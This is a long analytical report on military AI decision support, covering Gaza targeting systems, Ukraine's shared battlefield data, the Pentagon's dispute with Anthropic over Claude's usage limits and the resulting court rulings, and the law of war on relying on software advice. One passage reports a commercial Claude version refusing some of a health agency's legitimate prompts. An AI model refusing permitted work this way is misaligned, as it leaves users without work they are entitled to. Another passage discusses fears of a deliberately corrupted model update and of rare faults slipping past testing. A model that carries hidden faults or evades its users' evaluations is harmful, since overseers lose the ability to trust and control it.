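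The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told The Washington Post that claims its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, according to The New Zealand Herald. An officer could sign off after a 20-second review, so this requirement does not refute the testimony. The claim about accuracy could also be true of individual targets even if more civilians died overall, as in the example of System B.

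### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Kind of source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner was climbing when the Vincennes fired | Official inquiry with recorded data | The US military investigated itself and withheld parts of the report |
| The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system | Official inquiries in two countries | Much of the US material is secret |
| Israel's military uses AI to improve its combat effectiveness | Named official | He had led the military and had reason to praise it |
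| Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly | Anonymous testimony | Outsiders cannot check the figures or what counted as an error |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target | Anonymous testimony, from one source | Other units may have worked differently |
| Commanders' thresholds explain the outcomes better than hasty review | Inference from anonymous testimony | It does not rule out hasty review |

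The named official, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi, said in June 2023 that the military had harnessed AI "to enhance combat effectiveness" and gave its Targeting Directorate as an example, according to The Jewish Press (2024). His statement confirms that the military was using AI for such purposes before the war, but does not show how carefully officers reviewed the output during it.

A named official can also be wrong. Crowe initially said that the Iranian airliner had been diving and was outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The crew of the Vincennes had also reported a dive, and only the recorded data showed that this was wrong.

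The anonymous testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people who say they used the systems. Abraham has described two kinds of source in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*: whistleblowers who want the public to know what is happening, and people who speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. If both kinds described the same practice, their different motives would make the account more credible. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that targeting procedures are believed to vary between commanders and sectors, so an accurate account of one unit may not apply to others.

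*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that AI decision-support systems could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions. This is a reasonable reading, but where it concerns Lavender it depends on reports of the system's use, and scholarly analysis cannot make those reports more certain.

### Thresholds that commanders chose

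*What is Human in Judgment?* says in a footnote that the account of officers having only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". Citing Dwoskin, it instead attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. It does not explain why that reporting should outweigh the earlier testimony. The two explanations are also compatible, since a commander who accepts weak evidence that someone is a militant may also see little need for a long review.

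Two separate thresholds matter here. One is the score that somebody chooses as the cut-off for treating a person as a target, and lowering it adds people for whom the evidence is weaker. The other is the number of civilian deaths that commanders will accept in a strike. All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel' has led* reports that people familiar with the Israeli military's practices, including soldiers, told The Washington Post that the military had raised this number significantly above historic norms. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes testimony from +972 that the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a single commander.

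Invented numbers can show how the casualty limit interacts with the software:

civilian deaths a day = proposed targets × share approved × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose commanders approve 40% of proposed targets under a strict limit, and an average strike kills 0.5 civilians. Under a permissive limit, they approve 90%, and an average strike kills four civilians.

| Proposed targets a day | Civilian deaths, strict limit | Civilian deaths, permissive limit |
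|---|---|---|
| 10, found by analysts alone | 2 | 36 |
| 100, found with software | 20 | 360 |

The permissive limit multiplies the deaths by 18 and the software multiplies them by ten, so together they multiply them by 180. People chose the limit, but the software increases the number of targets it applies to tenfold. In this example every target is a real militant and every officer follows the rules, so more careful review would prevent these deaths only if officers could reject a strike that the limit allows.

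"Where's Daddy?" may have had a similar effect. If commanders are willing to attack someone at home, software that reports when the person arrives makes such attacks easier. They endanger the family even if Lavender identified the target correctly. Abraham described the bombing policy that accompanied these systems as "extremely permissive", according to Democracy Now!

The software may also have influenced the casualty limits. Some people who spoke to The Washington Post argued that automation made the higher limits possible because it quickly produced large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. The Jewish Press reports that, according to two people familiar with the operation, AI refilled the target list fast enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. When analysts could find only a few targets a week, the shortage limited the harm a permissive rule could do,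 and software can remove that limit without anyone deciding that more civilians should die.

Errors also increase with the number of identifications, and Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, warns that even a low error rate could put thousands of civilians at risk. Better evidence or a stricter cut-off would reduce wrong identifications, but addressing the deaths that commanders knowingly accept requires a different limit on how many they may accept. Investigators who examined only whether officers followed the software too readily would miss the deaths that this limit allowed.

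If the testimony about 20-second target reviews in the Gaza war is right, the reviewing officers had very little control. But their commanders may have had a great deal, since they chose the thresholds, the pace and the number of reviewers.

### Ukraine's shared battlefield data

Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva combine data from battlefield sensors, let users search it and make algorithmic recommendations, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*. Pooling the data lets a drone crew's sighting reach an artillery unit that never saw the target. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that AI platforms in Ukraine analyse sensor and signal data to suggest targets in real time and predict logistical needs.

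The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond its own radar, and shared data could have helped. But sharing can also spread a mistake. The crew of the Vincennes told the regional US commander that they were facing an F-14, and he agreed that they could fire after a warning. He had no usable live data link to check this. In a system like Delta, a wrong marker could mislead every unit that sees it, unless users can open the image or report it is based on and see how old that source is.

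A reported vehicle is easier to check than a Lavender score, because operators can often send another drone to look. A unit that watches its own strikes by drone may also learn within minutes that a target was not there, whereas an officer approving Lavender's suggestions might never learn that a man killed in a strike was a civilian. These differences suggest that checking is better in Ukraine, at least for vehicles and equipment, but this is an inference from how such systems work.

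Direct evidence on users is much weaker. Trabucco and Larsen interviewed seven Danish and US experts. Mysyshyn's doubts about human review in Ukraine are a named expert's judgement and don't measure how often units act on a wrong or outdated marker.

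## Case studies of state control over the companies that supply the systems

The US military relies on Palantir for Maven, and until autumn 2026 it also used Anthropic's Claude in that platform. Johansen and Kruck's study of autonomous weapons gives the fullest theory of how states try to control such companies.

### Why competent suppliers are hard to control

In the supplier-level trade-off, a state's need for expert companies gives them leverage over it, but controlling them tightly makes them less useful. Officials also have trouble judging the companies' work because they know less than the companies do. Johansen and Kruck add that commercial technology firms are useful partly because they differ from traditional defence contractors, which innovate for the state as their only customer. A commercial firm may become more like those contractors the more closely the state directs it.

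Johansen and Kruck distinguish four modes of control. In collaborative capacity-building, the state and companies pool their resources, and the companies cooperate because they want the partnership to continue. Under soft regulation, the state buys from companies and encourages voluntary guidelines. In centralised capacity-building, the state develops expertise in its own organisations so that it can do without the companies. Under hard regulation, it keeps buying from them but sets binding rules or contract terms, monitors compliance and punishes violations.

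Which mode a state chooses depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strongly the state competes with rivals:

| Mode of control | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | US period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
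| Hard regulation | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

Rapid technological change widens the companies' lead over officials, so the state has more to lose by restricting them. Strong rivalry makes the state less tolerant of their independence and more willing to spend on its own expertise. When change is rapid and rivalry is strong, the state needs the companies but also wants firm control over them. Hard regulation lets it keep more of their competence than replacing them would. Johansen and Kruck do not expect any mode to last, because each leaves officials dissatisfied with what they gave up.

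### Four phases in the United States

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI research was recovering from a long slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed the technology with universities and companies, with mixed results. Companies took the lead in the 2000s, and the yearly number of AI patents worldwide had almost tripled by 2010. The Pentagon mostly left the companies to regulate themselves. In Future Combat Systems, a programme for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner. This made it difficult for Pentagon leaders to oversee the programme, which was later cancelled.

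By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China, down from about seven times in 2010, and AI patenting had levelled off. The Pentagon expanded research in its own agencies and founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but struggled to compete with companies for skilled staff. In the early 2020s rivalry remained strong and innovation accelerated, with AI patents rising by 62.7% between 2021 and 2022. The government spent more on contractors, restricted exports of AI chips to China, and vetted the makers of drones it bought.

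Johansen and Kruck argue against three other explanations. Institutions may change easily in a young field, but that does not explain why successive reforms went in opposite directions. Party politics fits poorly because the light regulation of the Bush years continued under Obama, and centralised capacity-building began under Obama and peaked under Trump. If business lobbying were the cause, controls should have tightened when US companies fell behind foreign competitors, but they stayed at the forefront, and the chip export controls hurt some of them.

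The evidence for this pattern is thin because each combination of conditions occurs only once, in one country, so reclassifying a single period could break it. The mid to late 2010s are the most doubtful case. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in those years as moderate, partly because of the patent figures. But AlphaGo beat a world-class Go player in 2016, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If change was in fact strong, the theory predicts hard regulation for that period rather than centralised capacity-building.

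### From weapons to updated software

The basic trade-off should apply to decision support too, because companies have expertise that the military lacks. But the product differs in that a language model soon falls behind its competitors, so a military that wants the best one must keep accepting new versions. Each new version renews the supplier's leverage, even if the supplier has no access to the copy already in use.

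Classified imagery and reports give the military bargaining power over suppliers, which cannot reproduce them. But once a company's platform organises those data for thousands of users, changing platforms becomes a large project, which gives the supplier bargaining power too.

Language models are also general commercial products, and the Pentagon may be a minor customer. Its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic later told a court that the government's subsequent measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon could therefore put more pressure on the company through its influence over other customers than through its own purchases.

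Restrictions on what the military may do with a product bear on the broader aim of reliable access to the technology, which Johansen and Kruck attribute to states. These restrictions are not quite the shirking or slippage that concerns them, since the supplier may be doing excellent work.

### Google's withdrawal and dependence on Palantir

Google helped develop Maven's image recognition. After thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, the company told staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon could not make Google's engineers work on Maven, and the engineers had leverage over the company because it needed their skills.

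Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. The military was able to replace the company, though it is unclear how much accuracy or time it lost by doing so. Google eventually returned to this kind of work. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

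Google's withdrawal came during the phase that Johansen and Kruck call centralised capacity-building. If decision support had followed the same pattern as autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have tried to make itself able to do without companies. Instead it relied on other companies, including Palantir. The four phases therefore may not apply to decision support, even if the trade-off does.

Palantir is probably harder to replace than Google was, because so much of the military now works through Maven. To leave the platform, the Pentagon would have to rebuild its data connections, recreate access rules, and retrain users. It has not had to attempt this, so its dependence on Palantir is an inference and has not been measured. The Pentagon could test it by having a rival company reproduce one of Maven's workflows in an exercise, using exported data, and recording how long that takes.

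Palantir has been a willing supplier, so the lack of a public dispute with the company does not show that the Pentagon controls it. Dependence on a supplier matters most when the two sides want different things.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) notes that NATO has also bought Maven. European members may have less control than Washington does. They can stop buying the software, but US law gives their governments no power to compel a US company to supply it or to bar other American firms from dealing with that company.

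### Anthropic's two limits

The Anthropic dispute is much better documented, because both sides had to present evidence in court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither limit barred officers from using Claude to help analyse intelligence or find targets. The dispute was therefore mainly about uses other than decision support, but its outcome determined whether Claude could remain in decision-support systems.

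In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

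Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Claude a security risk on 3 March, three days after the war with Iran began. It gave its own units up to 180 days to remove Claude, and they continued to use it during the war.

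Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon held that the president and the law, not a company, should determine how the armed forces fight. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

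Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. Amodei denied wanting a say in particular operations and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

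Anthropic is well placed to judge how reliable its own model is. Its argument about surveillance is partly about what the law ought to allow, and a company has no special authority on that question, although it can decline to sell. The Pentagon has good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation. But it could have avoided this by switching to another model, and Anthropic had offered to ease the switch. The Pentagon's concern also does not explain why defence contractors should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

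### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the company cannot see what military users ask it. The evidence therefore did not support Michael's memorandum justifying the designation, which warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That ability would have given the company direct power over military action. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly whether the Pentagon was complying.

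The government changed its argument. Michael claimed on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They feared that Anthropic might supply a deliberately corrupted update.

Anthropic determines what a new version is like because it trains it. The appeals court in Washington relied on this point, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In this case, the supplier-level trade-off is that the military can keep a version it has tested and knows well, but then it forgoes the improvements in the next one.

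Testing makes the choice less stark, because the Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. The government's record did not explain why these evaluations were insufficient. At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

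The concern that testing can miss rare faults is valid. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 10,000, for example, a test with 1,000 random prompts would miss the fault about 90% of the time. But this also applies to every other company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difficulty of testing is a reason to test all suppliers' models more thoroughly, and it does little to justify excluding one supplier.

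A supplier can also restrict users without meaning to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An analyst is probably more likely to encounter an unexpected refusal like this than deliberate sabotage. A military can check for such refusals by testing each new version on its routine tasks before adopting it.

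### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which is why both sides can claim a victory. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic under the older law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that openly refusing a contract term does not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

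The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply-chain concern about it before March 2026. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she accepted that it may choose any AI supplier.

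On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns deliberate subversion and does not cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings do not directly conflict.

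Neither ruling is likely to be final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still under way in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Huamani reported in August that the government was expected to challenge Lin's ruling. Congress may also intervene. A defence bill before it in July would have prohibited designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

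The designation is a severe example of hard regulation, the mode that Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts when technology is changing fast and rivalry is strong. It also affects companies that have no quarrel with the Pentagon. CCIA, an industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Some may accept terms they would otherwise have refused, which would give the state more control. Others may stay out of military work, and the state would lose access to their competence.

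### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order covered every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably had to accept "any lawful use" in new contracts. Under that clause, the law sets the limits on use, so those limits can change if the law does.

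OpenAI may still have kept some protection through a "safety layer" that it reportedly agreed with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that later leaked, though he was criticising a direct competitor. The layer's value would depend on what it does and who can change it. If it can block requests while people are using the model, it could interfere with an operation more directly than Anthropic's limits, which were only written terms. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both how a restriction works and what the contract permits.

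### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). On 11 September it was still preparing to move its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The removal thus took about seven months from the designation.

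The break may not be complete. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. It is unclear whether the agency still uses it.

Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, since the claim makes Palantir's platform look robust. The claim would be easy to check by comparing how accurately and quickly the old and new models do the same tasks.

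If Sankar is right, the case suggests that a supplier's leverage comes from being hard to replace and not from competence alone. Claude was highly capable, but several companies offered comparable products, so the Pentagon could drop it and still use language models. Smaller firms also benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defence startups suddenly receiving calls from generals. The Pentagon might be in a much weaker position if one company's model were clearly better than the rest, or if it wanted to drop Palantir.

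### Decision sovereignty and the cost of replaceability

Wei and Shu propose that governments design their systems so they can drop any supplier. They call this aim decision sovereignty, meaning that the state keeps control over six elements of a decision that AI supports. The last column of this table applies their list to Claude, using the facts in Lin's ruling. The routing entry is the least certain.

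| Element | What the state should decide | Who decided it for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, within Anthropic's two limits |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task | Probably the Pentagon and Palantir |
| Versions | When to adopt, keep or restore a version | The Pentagon approved versions that Anthropic had trained |
| Constraints | What the system refuses, and which cases go to a senior reviewer | Partly Anthropic, through training and the contract |
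| Audit | What the system records and who can inspect it | Mostly the Pentagon |
| Action | Who gives final approval | The Pentagon |

On this reading, the Pentagon already had most of the control that Wei and Shu recommend. Anthropic mainly had influence over constraints and the content of new versions.

Wei and Shu propose putting a layer of state-owned software between the models and their users. It would choose a model for each task, convert every model's output into a common format, apply the state's own rules, keep records and require a person's approval before any action. If a supplier withdrew or changed its policy, the state could switch to another model while keeping its rules and records.

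The proposal is an untested outline. Wei and Shu base it on their own method, the Energetic Paradigm, and withhold the details as a trade secret, even though the plan is meant to make governments less dependent on proprietary technology. A state-owned layer also cannot remove a refusal that a supplier has trained into a model, although it can send the task to another model. If the Pentagon hired Palantir to build the layer, it could replace models easily but would depend even more on Palantir.

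Making models replaceable also reduces competence, by an amount Wei and Shu do not estimate. A common format may leave out features that only the best model has. Staff must test and maintain a second model they may never need, and a system designed to work with several models may get less out of each.

A hypothetical two-year contract illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and ease of replacing the model. Suppose a system built closely around one model gets 90% of tasks right, while a system designed so that the model can be replaced gets 87% with the same model. If the supplier withdraws, the first system falls to 50% for six months while engineers rebuild it around a second model, then rises to 83%. The other system switches to the second model at once and gets 80%.

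If the supplier stays, replaceability costs three percentage points for 24 months, or 72 point-months. If the supplier withdraws, replaceability gains 30 points for six months and loses three points for the other 18, a net gain of 126 point-months. The state breaks even when:

126 × chance of withdrawal = 72 × chance of no withdrawal

This gives a break-even chance of about 36%. Below that, the closely built system is more accurate on average. If the loss from the common format were one point instead of three, the break-even chance would fall to about 12%, so the case for replaceability depends heavily on the size of that loss, which only a trial could measure.

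An average over two years may also be the wrong measure. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal days into a war. It could give its units months to comply because Anthropic could not switch off the models already in use. A state whose supplier could cut off access at once might accept a much larger loss of everyday accuracy to avoid six months of poor performance during a war.

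## Legal analysis: how the law of war treats advice and autonomous weapons

Under an "any lawful use" clause, most of the remaining limits on use in war come from international humanitarian law, which has no special rule for software that gives advice. The law binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, whether their information comes from a scout, a satellite or a language model. Lawyers disagree about how far those people may rely on a machine's output. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is still in preparation, is meant to guide commanders and their legal advisers.

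### The rules on attack

Suppose a commander's software identifies a house as an enemy command post with 88% confidence and estimates that bombing it would kill three civilians nearby. Three rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions govern what the commander does next. Much of their content is also customary law, which binds states that are not party to the treaty, such as the United States and Israel.

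Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. The commander must therefore decide whether the house is a military objective. The treaty sets no percentage threshold, but it requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a house is not in military use. Rules of engagement often also require "positive identification", which *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Targeting Support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's law blog, describes as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. A score of 88% does not provide that certainty unless the commander has grounds to trust it, because a program can be far less accurate than its reported confidence, as the Air Force's experimental program was.

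The rule on precautions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Breeze (2023) notes in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* that this standard is not absolute. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The commander could ask how old the images of the house are, send a drone to look, use a smaller bomb or wait until the neighbours have left.

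Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to judge whether destroying this command post is worth three civilian lives. The estimate of three deaths assumes that the building has been correctly identified. If there is a 12% chance that it is only a house, with ten civilians living in it, the expected number of civilian deaths rises from three to 4.2. Doubt about what the building is falls mainly under the principle of distinction, but a commander who sees only the figure three could easily forget that doubt.

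### Foreseeing effects and relying on advice

The user of an autonomous weapon makes these judgements before activating it. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the legal concern is whether the judgements will remain valid throughout the attack. If a weapon searches a valley for armoured vehicles for two hours, its user has to foresee what else might enter the valley and limit the weapon's targets, area and duration accordingly. A column of refugees arriving after an hour could invalidate a sound judgement. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if it is too opaque for users to understand or predict its effects.

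With decision support, a person can check the house again before the strike, so this problem does not arise directly. For Blanchard and Bruun, the legal question is how far people may rely on the output when they assess whether an attack is lawful. Even an entirely predictable system can raise this question. An army may know that one in ten of its software's recommendations is wrong, but its officers still have to work out which ones.

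The ICRC maintains that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, but some lawyers deny that existing law requires human judgement in selecting targets. This disagreement matters most for autonomous weapons, because with decision support a person still formally makes the decision. It also matters for decision support if that person contributes almost nothing. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, therefore extend the idea of meaningful human control to decision support. They would require decision-makers to be able to check whether the system has perceived the world correctly, form a considered view of its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of following it, and filter out bad advice. In their view, the person's most important role is to act as a fail-safe by catching errors that the system cannot.

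### How far a commander may rely on the output

Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and no rule obliges them to study every photograph themselves, so relying on software cannot be unlawful in itself. The ICRC says users must not treat the software's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment and must cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026), of the campaign group Article 36, call for new rules against using such systems even as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Their proposal suggests that current law does not clearly forbid an officer from giving the software's output the most weight.

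Dorsey and Bo analyse reliance on decision-support systems under the duty to take precautions, which applies throughout the targeting cycle and not only at approval. They criticise the assumption that these systems are benign because they merely assist people. The systems help identify, select and nominate targets, so much of the legally important work may be over before the approving officer sees anything. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey adds that people often treat software errors as not critical because they expect human oversight to correct them. But software can generate target lists so long that staff skip the steps that would verify each target, which removes the oversight that was expected to catch the errors.

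Whether it is unlawful to skip a check depends on whether the check was feasible, which depends partly on the time available. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, from pressure that is induced, as when commanders expect officers to keep up with the software. Inherent pressure can excuse a short check. It is much harder to see why induced pressure should, since an armed force could then escape its duty to verify targets by demanding more targets than its staff can examine.

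The treaty does not settle this point, and an armed force could argue that speed has military value, for example by preventing an enemy from regrouping. That argument is convincing for a rocket launcher about to fire, but far less so for a building that has been on a list for months. Competent software therefore does not lower the legal standard of verification, even if it makes the standard harder to meet in practice.

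An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, accepts that generating targets rapidly can be seen as falling short of the duty to take feasible precautions. It responds that the Israeli military's standing procedures include several steps to confirm that each target is military and to minimise harm to civilians. Such procedures are relevant evidence, but whether an attack was lawful depends on what officers did before it.

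Lavender reportedly had a 10% error rate. If officers know that one name in ten is wrong, they will find it very hard to justify skipping a practicable check that would catch many of the errors. Amoroso and colleagues treat the error rate itself as proof of a violation. They argue that by using the system, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. This goes too far, because human intelligence also contains errors, and the law forbids attacking without feasible verification but does not forbid every mistake. The 10% is also the error rate among the people the system marked, not among those attacked, and an effective review would have removed some of the wrong names.

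### When the law might require using the software

Better information can also help an attacker comply with the law. The ICRC says careful use of AI may allow faster and more thorough analysis, which can reduce the risk to civilians. Software could track where civilians are gathering and alert troops, recognise the red cross or another protective emblem, or help staff choose a weapon that would do less damage. Dorsey, whose paper focuses on the risks, agrees that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

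The duty to do everything feasible might sometimes oblige a commander to consult such a tool. Suppose a headquarters has software that reliably detects people in thermal images and could check the house in two minutes. If the strike can wait that long, consulting the software is feasible. A commander who refuses out of distrust of computers may then have failed to take a precaution, so algorithm aversion can be as serious a legal fault as automation bias.

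This duty would apply only when the software is available and works in the conditions at hand, and the commander would not have to obey it. If it detects nobody, the commander still has to consider people in the basement. The argument also applies better to software that looks for civilians around a proposed target, which is a means of verification, than to software that proposes 100 more targets. However accurate the second kind is, no rule on precautions requires an army to find more things to attack. Supporters of military AI sometimes cite the protection of civilians as a reason to adopt both kinds of software.

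### Proportionality as a calculation

Proportionality seems the easiest of the three rules to automate, because software can estimate civilian deaths. Dorsey worries that commanders will then treat the whole assessment as arithmetic. This trend predates AI. Several armed forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. If the cut-off is five, a strike expected to kill three civilians is still unlawful if the target is one unimportant lorry. Dorsey fears that officers forget this difference, and that software that produces estimates faster will make the problem worse. Officers may also anchor on the first estimate they see. An officer who starts from three deaths may raise the estimate too little after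 learning that a family has moved in next door.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey draws on, distinguishes software that supplies information for a proportionality assessment from software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. She considers the second kind unfit for this task for three reasons. Proportionality depends on the particular case, while a machine-learning model bases its output on the case's resemblance to past data. It requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. And it involves valuing human life, which in Woodcock's view a machine cannot do.

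The second reason is the strongest. Somebody must decide how many civilian deaths a destroyed command post is worth in order to turn the two sides into one score, and software can only apply that decision. An engineer or a distant headquarters would then have made the central legal judgement before anyone knew the facts of the attack. The first reason is weaker because commanders also reason from past cases, and a better model might take in more of the circumstances.

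None of this rules out software that estimates how many civilians an attack would kill. Some states already computerise these estimates, and their commanders use them as one source among several. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the estimate is a prediction, and deciding whether that many deaths would be excessive is a judgement. Woodcock warns that even this software can distort the assessment if its data are poor or biased, or if nobody can tell how it reached its figure. For example, it may count a building as empty because nobody there uses a mobile phone. Staff can reduce that risk by showing the commander a range and the main assumptions alongside the figure.

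### The reasonable commander

Courts and lawyers judge proportionality by the standard of the reasonable military commander. They ask what a competent, reasonably well-informed commander, making reasonable use of the information available, would have decided in the same situation, without the benefit of hindsight. An attack that kills a hidden family may therefore have been lawful if the commander carefully verified that the house was a command post. A strike approved without checking any information may have been unlawful even if nobody was hurt.

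Software complicates this standard because whether a commander acted reasonably now also depends on what the commander knew about the software. It is reasonable to rely on a detector that has passed tests in similar terrain, but much less reasonable to rely on one untested there. If superiors or suppliers withheld the test results, the commander may have acted reasonably even though the state as a whole did not.

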